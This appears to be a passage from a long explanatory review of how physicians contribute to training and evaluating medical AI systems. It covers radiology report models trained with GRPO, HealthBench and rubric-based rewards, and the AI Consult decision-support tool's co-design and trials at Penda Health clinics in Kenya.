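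### Stored feedback and live feedback

In all four projects, radiologists contributed before training, after it, or both, but none of them scored drafts while the model was learning.

| Project | Practitioners' contribution before training | What guided the model during training | Practitioners' contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | Reference reports; judgments behind RadCliQ | Automatic measures and a language-model judge | Four radiologists rated reports and classified errors |
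| RadVLM with GRPO | Reference reports; judgments behind RadCliQ | Mainly RadCliQ | None; automatic tests only |
| DobicVLM | About 1,000 reports | Four written rules | Four physicians rated reports on 69 cases |
| GazeX | Eye movements and dictated reports from five radiologists | Imitation of the recordings | None; comparison with stored recordings |

Practitioners contributed stored feedback before training, without seeing the new model's drafts. With live feedback, practitioners would judge the model's drafts, and their judgments would change the model before it wrote the next batch. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) makes a similar distinction between passive assessment by experts and training in which their judgments shape the model.

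The difference matters because stored feedback doesn't change when a model makes a new kind of mistake. The radiologists whose judgments influenced RadCliQ had never seen UniRG-CXR. If the model learns to write a misleading phrase that RadCliQ does not penalize, nobody will flag it until the final evaluation.

A few projects come closer to live feedback. *Adaptive Human-LLMs Interaction Collaboration* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining reinforcement learning with interaction between people and a model that writes medical reports. It is a six-page extended abstract from CHI, a human-computer interaction conference that usually uses this format for early work. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues) inserts sentence-level corrections into a model's drafts during GRPO training. A hospital could in principle use the same mechanism with corrections from its own radiologists.

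### Why radiologists rarely score drafts during training

The main obstacle is the number of drafts. RadVLM's training had 300 steps, each with 512 requests and eight drafts per request, or 4,096 drafts per step and about 1.2 million in total. If a radiologist spent one minute on each draft, a single step would take 68 hours and the whole run about ten years of full-time work. Even the RadCliQ software was too slow at first, so the team ran 32 copies at once.

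Careful judgments can take much longer than a minute. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours making 75 judgments about edits to hospital discharge summaries, or 18 minutes each. Adewuyi and colleagues say cost limited even their final evaluation to 69 cases.

Developers can train on fewer examples. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found that training on 20% of the data, chosen for variety and the model's uncertainty, worked as well as training on all of it. The same reduction would still leave RadVLM's radiologist with two years of work, so radiologists could realistically score only a small sample of drafts, with software scoring the rest.

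Waiting for these scores would also leave expensive computers idle. If training continued during the wait, the scores would apply to drafts from an older version of the model. Training in rounds would avoid this. Xiao and colleagues retrained their model three times on its own new reports, using automatic judges. Radiologists could take a week between rounds to examine a sample of reports and correct the reward. This would be slower than live feedback, but fast enough to catch missing referrals or 93-character reports.

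Disagreement between radiologists causes a less obvious problem. Suppose one radiologist scores four drafts 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, while another scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here, it turns these averages into advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. The model would then learn to write the kinds of report that the radiologists disagreed about and to avoid the kind that both found mediocre.

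Developers could leave out groups of drafts on which readers disagree strongly, or first ask the readers to settle on a shared standard, as the Legal Track did by giving one lawyer the final say. But some differences are legitimate, because a remote clinic and a specialist hospital need different reports. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that users can adjust without retraining, either to mention more possible findings and accept more false alarms, or to do the opposite.

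Rare findings are difficult for any version of GRPO because it can reinforce only what the model already writes. If the model mentions a rare fracture in 1% of its drafts for an X-ray that shows one, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts mentions it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, even a perfect radiologist would have no correct draft to reward. The RadVLM results fit this concern. Training with RadCliQ raised the pooled CheXbert score by eight points, but it raised the score that weights all labels equally by only about three, and three older models still did better on that second score.

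A correction can add a fracture the model missed, which a score cannot do. Hospitals may be able to collect corrections without much extra work. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that many products already let radiologists correct the software's predictions. It recommends training on part of a hospital's data and keeping a separate internal test set to check performance. It also suggests active learning, in which the software asks people to label the cases it would learn most from.

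But corrections need filtering before a model is trained on them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues examined 30,000 patient encounters in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by a commercial AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that could not be inferred from the model's input, such as a recent laboratory result. A radiologist might similarly add to a report that the patient has a fever. Such additions may be true, but a model trained on them can learn to invent similar details.

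The researchers could not publish the real edits, so they tested the problem with simulated ones. GPT-5.5 edited AI-written discharge summaries to match what clinicians had originally written. Models trained on all the edits included more of the right clinical details but also more unsupported ones. The accuracy of one model's summaries fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team removed edits that the patient's earlier notes did not support before training, the models kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the harm.

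Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and reached a similar conclusion. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summaries were at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases. Ten patients is a small sample, and simulated edits may differ from those a busy clinician would make. For one of the models, the filter's results also matched clinicians' judgments on only 78% of the edits the clinicians checked for support in the notes.

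## Physicians' scoring criteria as tests and as rewards

Radiologists cannot score a million drafts during training, and software that compares drafts with an old report repeats the report's omissions. Physicians can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a model can check any number of answers against it. Developers can use the rubric as a test, a reward or both.

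### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test built on physicians' rubrics, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it. The test has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

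The tested model writes a reply to the last message in the conversation. GPT-4.1 then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes. The score is:

Score = points of all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test in a UK government software collection, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. Suppose her rubric has only three of the criteria in that example:

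- explains how to monitor safety (+7)
- addresses her fear of needles (+6)
- invents clinical information (−8)

A reply that explains monitoring but ignores the needles scores 7/13, or 54%. A reply that covers both but invents a detail scores (7 + 6 − 8)/13, or 38%. The weights therefore express a medical judgment, which a preference pair cannot do.

### Agreement between physicians and the grading model

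To test the grader, 186 physicians judged whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, both ranging from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

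Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where each case was one answer judged against one criterion. Most cases had two judges, who would agree about 65% of the time by chance. This gives a kappa of just under 0.4, close to the 0.36 for relevance judgments in the New Jersey project.

Little of the disagreement between physicians arises because some grade more strictly than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Developers could add the missing facts, but the improvement would probably be small, because missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

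The choice of grader also affects the scores. When Inspect Evals graded 250 conversations with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3 scored about 50% instead of 60%. On a harder set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. Scores from different graders are not comparable. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health subset that clinicians reviewed, uses graders from several companies.

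### Newer tests and scores

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which covers medical consultations, documentation and research. According to *HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote the conversations while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, and at least three physicians reviewed each rubric over three phases. OpenAI chose the examples from a pool of 15,079, partly because its own models found them difficult. In about a third of the examples, physicians had tried to expose the model's weaknesses.

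GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians answered questions in their own specialty, with internet access and no time limit. According to LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 by June 2026, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores are not comparable.

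Physicians working without AI scored only 13% on the original HealthBench. The low score probably reflects the test's design as much as the physicians' ability. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, and a busy doctor may write two sentences where a model writes a page.

There is better evidence that the models improved. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing answers from models and from other physicians. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the panel judged written answers, not what happened to patients.

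OpenAI has since developed another test, MentalHealthBench, with more than 80 licensed experts (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It also tested whether models could carry out tasks in simulated patient records, such as drafting ibuprofen instructions for a child's carer. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated 99% of GPT-6 Astra's work on 325 such tasks clinically safe.

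### Turning criteria into rewards

The HealthBench formula can also serve as the reward in GRPO, with a grader scoring each answer against the rubric.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Physicians did not write these rubrics. GPT-4o produced an average of 7.5 criteria per question from a reference answer. The researchers compared five kinds of reward:

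- one overall score from 1 to 10, without a reference answer
- one overall score based on a comparison with the reference answer
- a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise"
- criteria for the particular question, checked separately and added up by weight
- the same criteria, which the grader read together before giving one overall score

The last method worked best. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the method that used an overall score without a reference answer, but only slightly higher than the one that used an overall score with a reference answer. The fixed list did worse than the question-specific criteria because it missed what mattered in each case.

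A second experiment included physicians' own rubrics. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What guided training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---:|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall score, no reference answer | 23.9 |
| Overall score, with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0 |
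| Physicians' criteria | 34.8 |
| Model-written criteria, with reference answer | 35.9 |

The physicians' criteria worked about as well as those a model derived from reference answers. The difference of 1.1 points is probably within the margin of error, since Inspect Evals found a standard error of about two points for 250 conversations, which implies about one point for 1,000. Removing the reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points, so medical knowledge seems to matter, but physicians may not need to write the criteria themselves. A hospital could ask them to write good answers and have a model turn those into criteria.

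Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method clearly beat scoring each answer as a whole against a reference answer, but its lead in their table is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test answers, so some of the gains may reflect biases in its grading.

In another comparison, the model scored 37.2% with or without negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes are common or dangerous. Physicians may be better at this, but the experiment did not separately test negative criteria written by physicians.

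### Checklists for explaining medical reports

In *G-CARL* (2026), Xie, Chen and colleagues at Baidu had clinicians correct the rubrics before training. The team used 2,450 online consultations in which patients uploaded medical reports and asked what they meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each case, and clinicians revised and completed it. Essential items were worth 4 or 5 points and optional ones 1 or 2. Responses lost 1 or 2 points for pitfalls, such as ignoring the patient's main worry.

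Checklist reward = (points for items met − points for pitfalls) / total positive points

The result cannot fall below 0. A separate reward covers factual accuracy, since a checklist may not anticipate every false statement. Software splits the answer into claims and searches textbooks, guidelines and drug labels for evidence. A claim counts as valid only if the evidence supports it and it is relevant to the patient.

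The factual reward uses the F1 formula, with coverage in place of recall. Precision is the share of claims that are valid, and coverage is the number of valid claims divided by a target for the case, capped at 1. Suppose the target is eight and an answer makes ten claims, eight of them valid. Precision is 0.8, coverage is 1 and the reward is 0.89. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, which don't count as valid, precision falls to 0.4 and the reward to 0.57. This penalty could prevent the padding that made CheXalign's reports so long.

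The total reward gives facts a weight of 40%, the checklist 30% and a prescribed layout for the model's reasoning 30%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 test cases.

| Training | Overall quality | Supported claims (%) | Checklist items met (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.63 | 93.5 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 1.72 | 94.2 | 63.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with one overall score | 1.77 | 95.9 | 65.5 |
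| G-CARL | 1.83 | 96.6 | 72.2 |

GPT-5.2 rated overall quality using a rubric written by clinicians. The rating fell to 1.79 when the team replaced the case-specific checklists with a fixed list, and to 1.73 when it removed the search for evidence. The search therefore seems to have contributed more than the case-specific checklists.

Three clinicians also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred G-CARL to the other trained versions, by 136 cases to 85 for medical accuracy and by 106 to 64 for meeting the patient's needs. Fifty people without medical training found its answers easier to understand. These comparisons are the best evidence that G-CARL's gains go beyond a higher score on its own checklist.

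Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80.3% of checklist items, more than any other model. It may be the strongest model in the comparison, but it also drafted the checklists, which may have raised its score. Clinicians who start from a draft may correct its errors without noticing what it leaves out. Having some clinicians write checklists from scratch would show how much the drafts influence them.

### What a rubric can miss

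Physicians find some of their reasoning hard to put into criteria. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians worked on rubrics for an AI tool built into patient record software. One complained that the rubrics "tended to be very generic", and another complained that scoring sometimes meant looking for differences that did not matter. Cases involving long mental health conversations or complex cancer treatment took more time than others.

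The clinicians still rated their confidence in their rubrics 4 out of 5, but people cannot easily notice what they take for granted. A physician might not write "do not tell a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday" because no colleague would say that. This project had a second clinician repeat the work, which can catch one person's oversight but may miss an assumption that both share. Physicians who read a model's actual answers are more likely to find such gaps. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that it turns their feedback into rubrics. It describes the rubrics as a way to measure progress and does not mention using them as rewards.

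The work takes much less time than scoring every draft. The 20 clinicians needed a median of 18 minutes per case. At that rate, one clinician could work through 5,000 cases in 1,500 hours. Software could then apply the rubrics to millions of answers.

A model can also meet the criteria and still give a bad answer, as when DobicVLM's referrals got worse under its written rules. G-CARL gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with 20 claims, one of them dangerously wrong, has a precision of 0.95. With full coverage, the factual reward falls from 1 to 0.97 and the total reward by only about 0.01. A better layout or one more checklist item could easily offset that. Developers could give zero reward to any answer with a potentially fatal error, but a grader's mistakes would then do more damage.

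Length causes a similar problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), discusses this effect. The benchmark's standard score corrects for length. A high average may also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on the original HealthBench was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies.

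Software can check some answers directly, such as a drug dose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites research in which combining such checks with rubrics for open questions worked better than either alone. Physicians can then focus their criteria on the parts that need judgment.

### Does writing criteria for pay count as participation?

Writing rubrics arguably counts as participation in design because the people who write them influence what the model learns to value. They can specify that inventing a detail is worse than leaving a worry unanswered, and developers can reuse that judgment for new models. Payment also makes participation easier for people with heavy workloads, such as the public defenders whom the Princeton team could not pay.

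But physicians who write scoring criteria may have no say in what the product is for and may never use it. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that its developers paid 160 physicians, almost half of them in their first or second year of specialist training, to review medical questions and answers under a standard protocol. The physicians judged whether an answer was relevant, correct and sufficient, but the developers had already chosen these standards. Much of this resembles skilled contract work, and it usually counts as consultation on the scale that Delgado and colleagues describe.

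Whether physicians who write scoring criteria help design an AI tool depends on whether they can change the task, see how developers use their criteria, and object if the model learns the wrong thing from them. Being paid doesn't rule this out, since a paid physician can also have a vote on how a tool works. The physicians who wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench could define a good answer to a health question, but ChatGPT was already answering such questions by then.

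The medical software company Canvas Medical paid for clinicians to write rubrics for its note-writing tool, according to *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026). Five clinicians who evaluated the rubrics also contributed to the paper. Clinicians at Canvas Medical's customer organizations used the tool and gave feedback that led to improvements. These users could report that a note with a perfect score took too long to read, which a rubric author who never used the tool might not notice.

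## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: from co-design to a randomized trial

AI Consult is an AI tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Clinicians at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used it every day and helped change it, whereas physicians who write scoring criteria for a model may never use that model themselves. Researchers have since tested AI Consult in two large studies with real patients.

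Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask.

Penda had already tried simpler software, adding fixed decision trees to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, the trees raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions. After the release of ChatGPT, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw that a language model could comment on almost any visit. Korom, a doctor in management, therefore chose the task, and frontline clinicians influenced the tool later.

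### The first version waited for a question

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a type of advice and received comments from a general-purpose OpenAI model. Early users complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a prompt that asked for no more than a paragraph. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians chose this short version for 61% of their requests and the full version for 15%.

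Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used the first version in about 60% of visits. Obong'o and colleagues found lower use in the logs they analysed, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months and averaging 21.7%. The two estimates may cover different periods or kinds of visit, since the logs include dental and laboratory visits, in which staff rarely used the tool.

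Some clinicians told interviewers they used AI Consult only for complex or ambiguous cases. This saves time, but a clinician cannot ask for help with a mistake they have not noticed. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence was reducing use, and recommended looking for designs that do not depend on clinicians asking for help.

Clinicians seemed to like the advice they did request. They rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. But they often did not act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the full version. In 62% of those visits, the clinician changed nothing in the notes in response to the advice.

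In the same review, the outside physicians considered 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously. Penda's own quality team had found no harmful responses among the 99 it rated from an early sample. If each of those 99 had had the same 7.8% chance of being rated harmful, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups therefore probably applied different standards or read different kinds of response.

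Clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk. Some of the harmful advice may have counted as adopted because the clinician changed nothing after seeing it. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes.

### What testing with clinicians changed

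The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit and returns one of three signals:

- green, a tick that means the model has no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red, a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing the decision. In one case, though, a clinician added anaemia to the diagnosis after a red alert flagged it. The patient, a two-year-old, had been vomiting and a blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician had recorded only tonsillitis.

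Penda first tried calling the model when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. The final version calls the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to something else.

This solution caused a new problem, which Penda discovered in testing:

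1. While the clinician was typing the notes, a red alert about an earlier field appeared.
2. The clinician clicked to acknowledge it.
3. The software treated the click as a sign that the clinician had finished the notes, and sent the half-written text to the model.
4. The model could then return another red alert about the unfinished notes, and the cycle began again.

Engineers stopped the loop by programming the software to ignore clicks that only acknowledge an alert. The model had correctly identified the notes as incomplete, so testing only its medical accuracy could have missed the problem.

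The prompt defines the thresholds for the three colours in words rather than numbers, and gives examples of cases for each colour. Penda included examples to make sure that missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, triggered a red alert. It made the threshold for missing details in the patient's history more lenient. These details were reasonable to request, but providing them all would have required clinicians to take far more detailed notes than they were used to, and the frequent red alerts risked causing alert fatigue.

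Feedback from daily use led to further changes. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool alerted clinicians to missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Clinicians also waited after each entry in case a warning appeared, so Penda added the green tick to show that they could continue. Staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that responses had slowed because so many people were using the tool at once. Penda rewrote the code and cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

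All of these changes were to the prompt, its examples or the surrounding software, not to the weights of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the second version. Penda can therefore switch to another model and keep the clinicians' contribution, although it would have to test the thresholds again.

Clinicians also clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 19,493 responses. About 13% of the ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompts, and between 4% and 7% in later weeks. The ratings didn't include reasons, so Penda learned those from surveys, online discussions and watching people work.

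The frontline clinicians influenced when the tool interrupted them and what it asked for. They had less influence at the start, when Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification and tested the software with its IT staff.

### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. They report 20,589 visits for the AI group, while OpenAI reports 20,859 in its article, so someone probably swapped two digits.

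To measure quality, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI selected these physicians, as it had for its HealthBench test, and 29 were from Kenya. The physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI or what the study was about. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions:

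Relative reduction = 1 − (error rate with AI / error rate without AI)

Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Together, the two figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. The corresponding rates for diagnostic errors are about 35% and 29%. The improvement is large enough to matter in a network with 400,000 visits a year, but the raters still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits with AI.

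The raters judged what clinicians wrote, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who asked about a cough but did not record the answer could appear not to have asked. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better notes rather than better care. Changes in diagnosis or prescription are harder to explain by better notes.

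The physicians also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, lower than in the New Jersey search project. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

The colours were a useful but incomplete guide to quality, and a clinician who takes green as proof that nothing is wrong will miss many errors. The raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last signal about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

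All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved the quality of their care, but another 21 with access did not answer. Some complained that it kept changing its advice, or gave a red alert for injections even when the notes explained that the patient could not keep medicine down. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no outcome data.

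OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded raters reduce the risk of bias, but both organizations had an interest in a good result, which made an independently led trial valuable.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

At first, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any subject was red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

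Penda reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound and began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Training sessions used real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines. Penda told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues', and publicly recognized those who used the tool well.

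The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The table compares the reduction in errors before and after active deployment began, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month (%) | Main period (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| History | 16.7 (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8 (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8 (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3 (1.0 to 18.8) |
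| Diagnosis | 6.4 (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0 (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3 (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7 (6.8 to 18.3) |

The effect on diagnosis and treatment more than doubled, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the coaching. Penda also made the tool faster and revised its prompts during the first month, and clinicians had more practice by March. The intervals for the two periods overlap for every type of error, so chance may also explain some of the increase. Penda did not try the tool without coaching in some clinics, which would have separated the effect of coaching from these other causes.

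The left-in-red rate is a flawed target because, once managers compare clinicians by it, a clinician can improve their score by adding a sentence that clears the red alert without treating the patient differently. The physicians' ratings are better evidence because the raters never saw the colours. The coaching also failed to reach everyone, and toward the end the rate rose again among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts.

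Some clinicians seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first response on at least one subject was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group were avoiding some mistakes without being prompted, or at least writing notes that triggered fewer red responses.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit early in the first month. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

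### The randomized trial

Four days after the first study ended, a new trial began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the results. Researchers from Kenya and Britain led the trial, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. Some authors worked for Penda, and two held stock options in it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

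The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group they had been in. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the group, then decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

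Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The best estimate is that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not establish that the tool prevents treatment failures.

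### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Odds are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without a failure. The unadjusted odds ratio is:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted figure favours AI, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 8.6% of the other group's. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 1.9% and 13%.

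Such an imbalance can reverse a result if failures are more common at some clinics than at others. Suppose there are only two clinics, and AI reduces failures at both:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| Total | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common with or without AI. The trial's adjustment removes this distortion by largely comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, so that one clinician with many failures cannot dominate the result.

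This makes the adjusted figure the better estimate. The published odds ratios for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, which fits the explanation, but they do not show which clinics had the most failures. These 14 results are also weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

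The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and gave higher ratings to those written by clinicians with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for the completeness of the notes. These ratings support the main finding of the earlier study, and come from a different panel of physicians, all registered in Kenya.

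The trial found little change in specific decisions, however. Clinicians in the two groups were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, to prescribe malaria drugs properly and to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost $0.04. They had not planned this comparison, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

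The physicians then examined 1,000 red alerts. The table's first two columns describe the advice, and the last two describe the clinicians' response.

| Physicians' view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed in part | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Did not follow | 232 |
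| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | |

Almost 92% of the alerts were sound, but clinicians fully followed fewer than 20% of them. The physicians judged the clinicians' response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. These totals include 195 cases in which the clinician fully followed the advice. Even if the physicians judged all 195 of those responses unjustified, they must also have judged at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice unjustified, or about 65%.

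Alert fatigue could explain some of this, and so could practical obstacles. A clinician might skip a recommended test because the patient refused it or could not pay, and the notes might not mention that. The review shows that clinicians left a lot of good advice unused but does not show why.

The 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts amount to a rate of 4.2%, which is low for any single alert, but a clinician who sees many patients a day will come across such advice regularly. The trial found no serious harm caused by the tool, although it was too small to rule out rare harms. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is seldom wrong.

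### Why fewer errors did not mean fewer failures

In both studies, physicians rated the work of clinicians with AI Consult more highly, and neither study found a clear difference in patient outcomes. Their headline findings seem further apart because the first study's was about error ratings, while the trial's was about patient outcomes.

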